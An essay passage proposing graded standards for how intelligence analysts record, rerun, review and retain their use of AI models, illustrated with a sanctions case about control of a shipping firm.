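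Nobody will read the full log, so the medium grade adds a one-page decision record. TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail* distinguishes an audit trail, which lists events and approvals, from a decision trail, which covers what evidence was available, what the AI did with it, what the human reviewer saw and who owned the decision. The page should contain the decision trail and explain why the analyst gave the task to a model. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that delegating a task to AI is a choice of method, so researchers should have to justify it, not merely disclose it. A reviewer can read the page in a few minutes and check anything doubtful against the full log.

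The more serious objection is that analysts will avoid any tool that logs them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026) claims that demanding and vague disclosure rules have led researchers to hide their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers. Of the mid-career respondents, 17% had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they would be willing to. These figures show that people conceal their use of AI, but not that strict rules are the reason. Academic authors also have different incentives from intelligence analysts.

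Still, a standard should not depend on voluntary effort. At low stakes, the scale requires almost nothing that software can't do automatically, and the approved tool should be more convenient than the alternatives. Managers should also be wary of using the log to grade people, because analysts who expect a score for every recorded judgement have good reason to try out doubtful ones where they won't be recorded. On this point the scale conflicts with the proposal in The Cipher Brief, which would score individual analysts.

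Reruns must use the same model version as the original session, because a rerun on a different model only provides a second opinion. If the analyst completes the reruns in the same week as the original session, the provider can retire the model afterwards without affecting the comparison. This costs far less than keeping an old model running for seven years, but later reviewers won't be able to ask the original model new questions.

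**Links from claims to evidence.** Links let a reviewer check the evidence without relying on the trace. The medium grade requires them only for claims that would change the judgement if they were false. At high stakes, the analyst also lists contrary evidence, because both people and models are bad at noticing omissions in reasoning.

**Reruns.** *Ensure accountability*, a guide from the publisher Frontiers, advises researchers to regenerate an interpretation two or three times to check that it is stable. That is a reasonable test for gross instability. If the model gives a different answer a third of the time, three independent runs have a 70% chance of revealing it. If it gives a different answer a tenth of the time, the chance falls to 27%. Twenty runs raise it to 88%, which is why the high grade requires 20. For the shipping case, 20 runs use at least 3.3 million tokens, mostly from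 rereading the same 12 documents. To limit the cost, the analyst can begin with three runs. If they already disagree, it makes more sense to read them and find out why than to pay for 17 more. The analyst then corrects the question, starts a new count and keeps the old runs on file, to guard against rewording the question until the model gives the desired answer.

**Disagreement.** The record should state how many runs gave each answer, because a reader who sees only one answer will assume that the model would give it again. The high grade also requires the reason the answers differ, because a difference over the meaning of "control" calls for a definition, while a difference over the credibility of a filing calls for more evidence. The record should include human dissent alongside these differences, as the article in *Studies in Intelligence* recommends.

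**Sign-off.** A signature is the easiest requirement to satisfy without doing the work it is meant to certify. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage* warns that existing tradecraft standards could become "a performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and a new form could make this worse. A completed form is also very legible, and Edmondson's *Judgment Under tempo* says that platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain.

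The high grade therefore requires the reviewer to write down what the evidence establishes and make at least one search of their own before reading the model's answer. These steps are hard to fake. They come first because explanations make people rely more on a model, whether it is right or wrong. The search also gives the reviewer a chance of finding evidence that the model missed. The organisation can test whether sign-off works by planting known errors in a few practice files and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch none, their signatures give no assurance, even if the files are complete.

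**Retention.** Keeping records for one year would match the existing rule for unstable intelligence sources, and keeping them for seven years would match the rule for audit files. Some high-stakes decisions can be challenged even later, and their records should be kept for as long as a challenge is possible. But an agency has to protect a record for as long as it keeps it, and a prompt alone can reveal whom the government is investigating. So the prompts that *Studies in Intelligence* recommends disclosing should normally go into the restricted record, and the published product should state what the model did.

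### The shipping firm at low and high stakes

Suppose the analyst has 40 shipping firms to examine and uses the model only to decide which to look at first. The software saves each session, the analyst opens the main source for each answer, and no one replays the sessions.

At this grade, a wrong "unlikely" is worse than a wrong "probably". A person will look more closely at a firm marked "probably" and find the mistake, but a firm marked "unlikely" goes to the bottom of the pile, and perhaps nobody looks at it again. The analyst should therefore spend any spare time checking firms that the model dismissed. Ten short checks are a better use of an afternoon than 20 replays of a single firm. If the model dismissed 30 firms, three of them wrongly, checking five at random would catch at least one mistake 43% of the time, and checking ten would do so 72% of the time.

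Suppose the government will seize one of the firm's ships if the answer is "probably". Before the session, the office defines "control" as the power to appoint most of the directors, either directly or through someone who acts on the owner's instructions. The analyst uses a dated snapshot, and the software stops the misspelled search because the name doesn't match the passport. The analyst corrects the spelling and continues the session. Suppose all 20 replays then finish and end in "probably".

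The reviewer starts with the filings, before seeing that answer. The sanctioned person's brother-in-law bought his shares in 2021 and can appoint two of the three directors, which is enough evidence that the brother-in-law controls the firm. To link the firm to the sanctioned person, the reviewer also needs evidence that the brother-in-law acts for that person, but the file contains only the family connection and a bank letter from 2019, two years before the sale.

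The reviewer shouldn't sign because they can't rebuild the argument, even though the record is complete, the model version is fixed and every replay reached the same conclusion. The report should say that the brother-in-law controls the firm and that his link to the sanctioned person is unproven. Before anyone seizes a ship, the office should find out who has signed for the firm's bank account since 2021.
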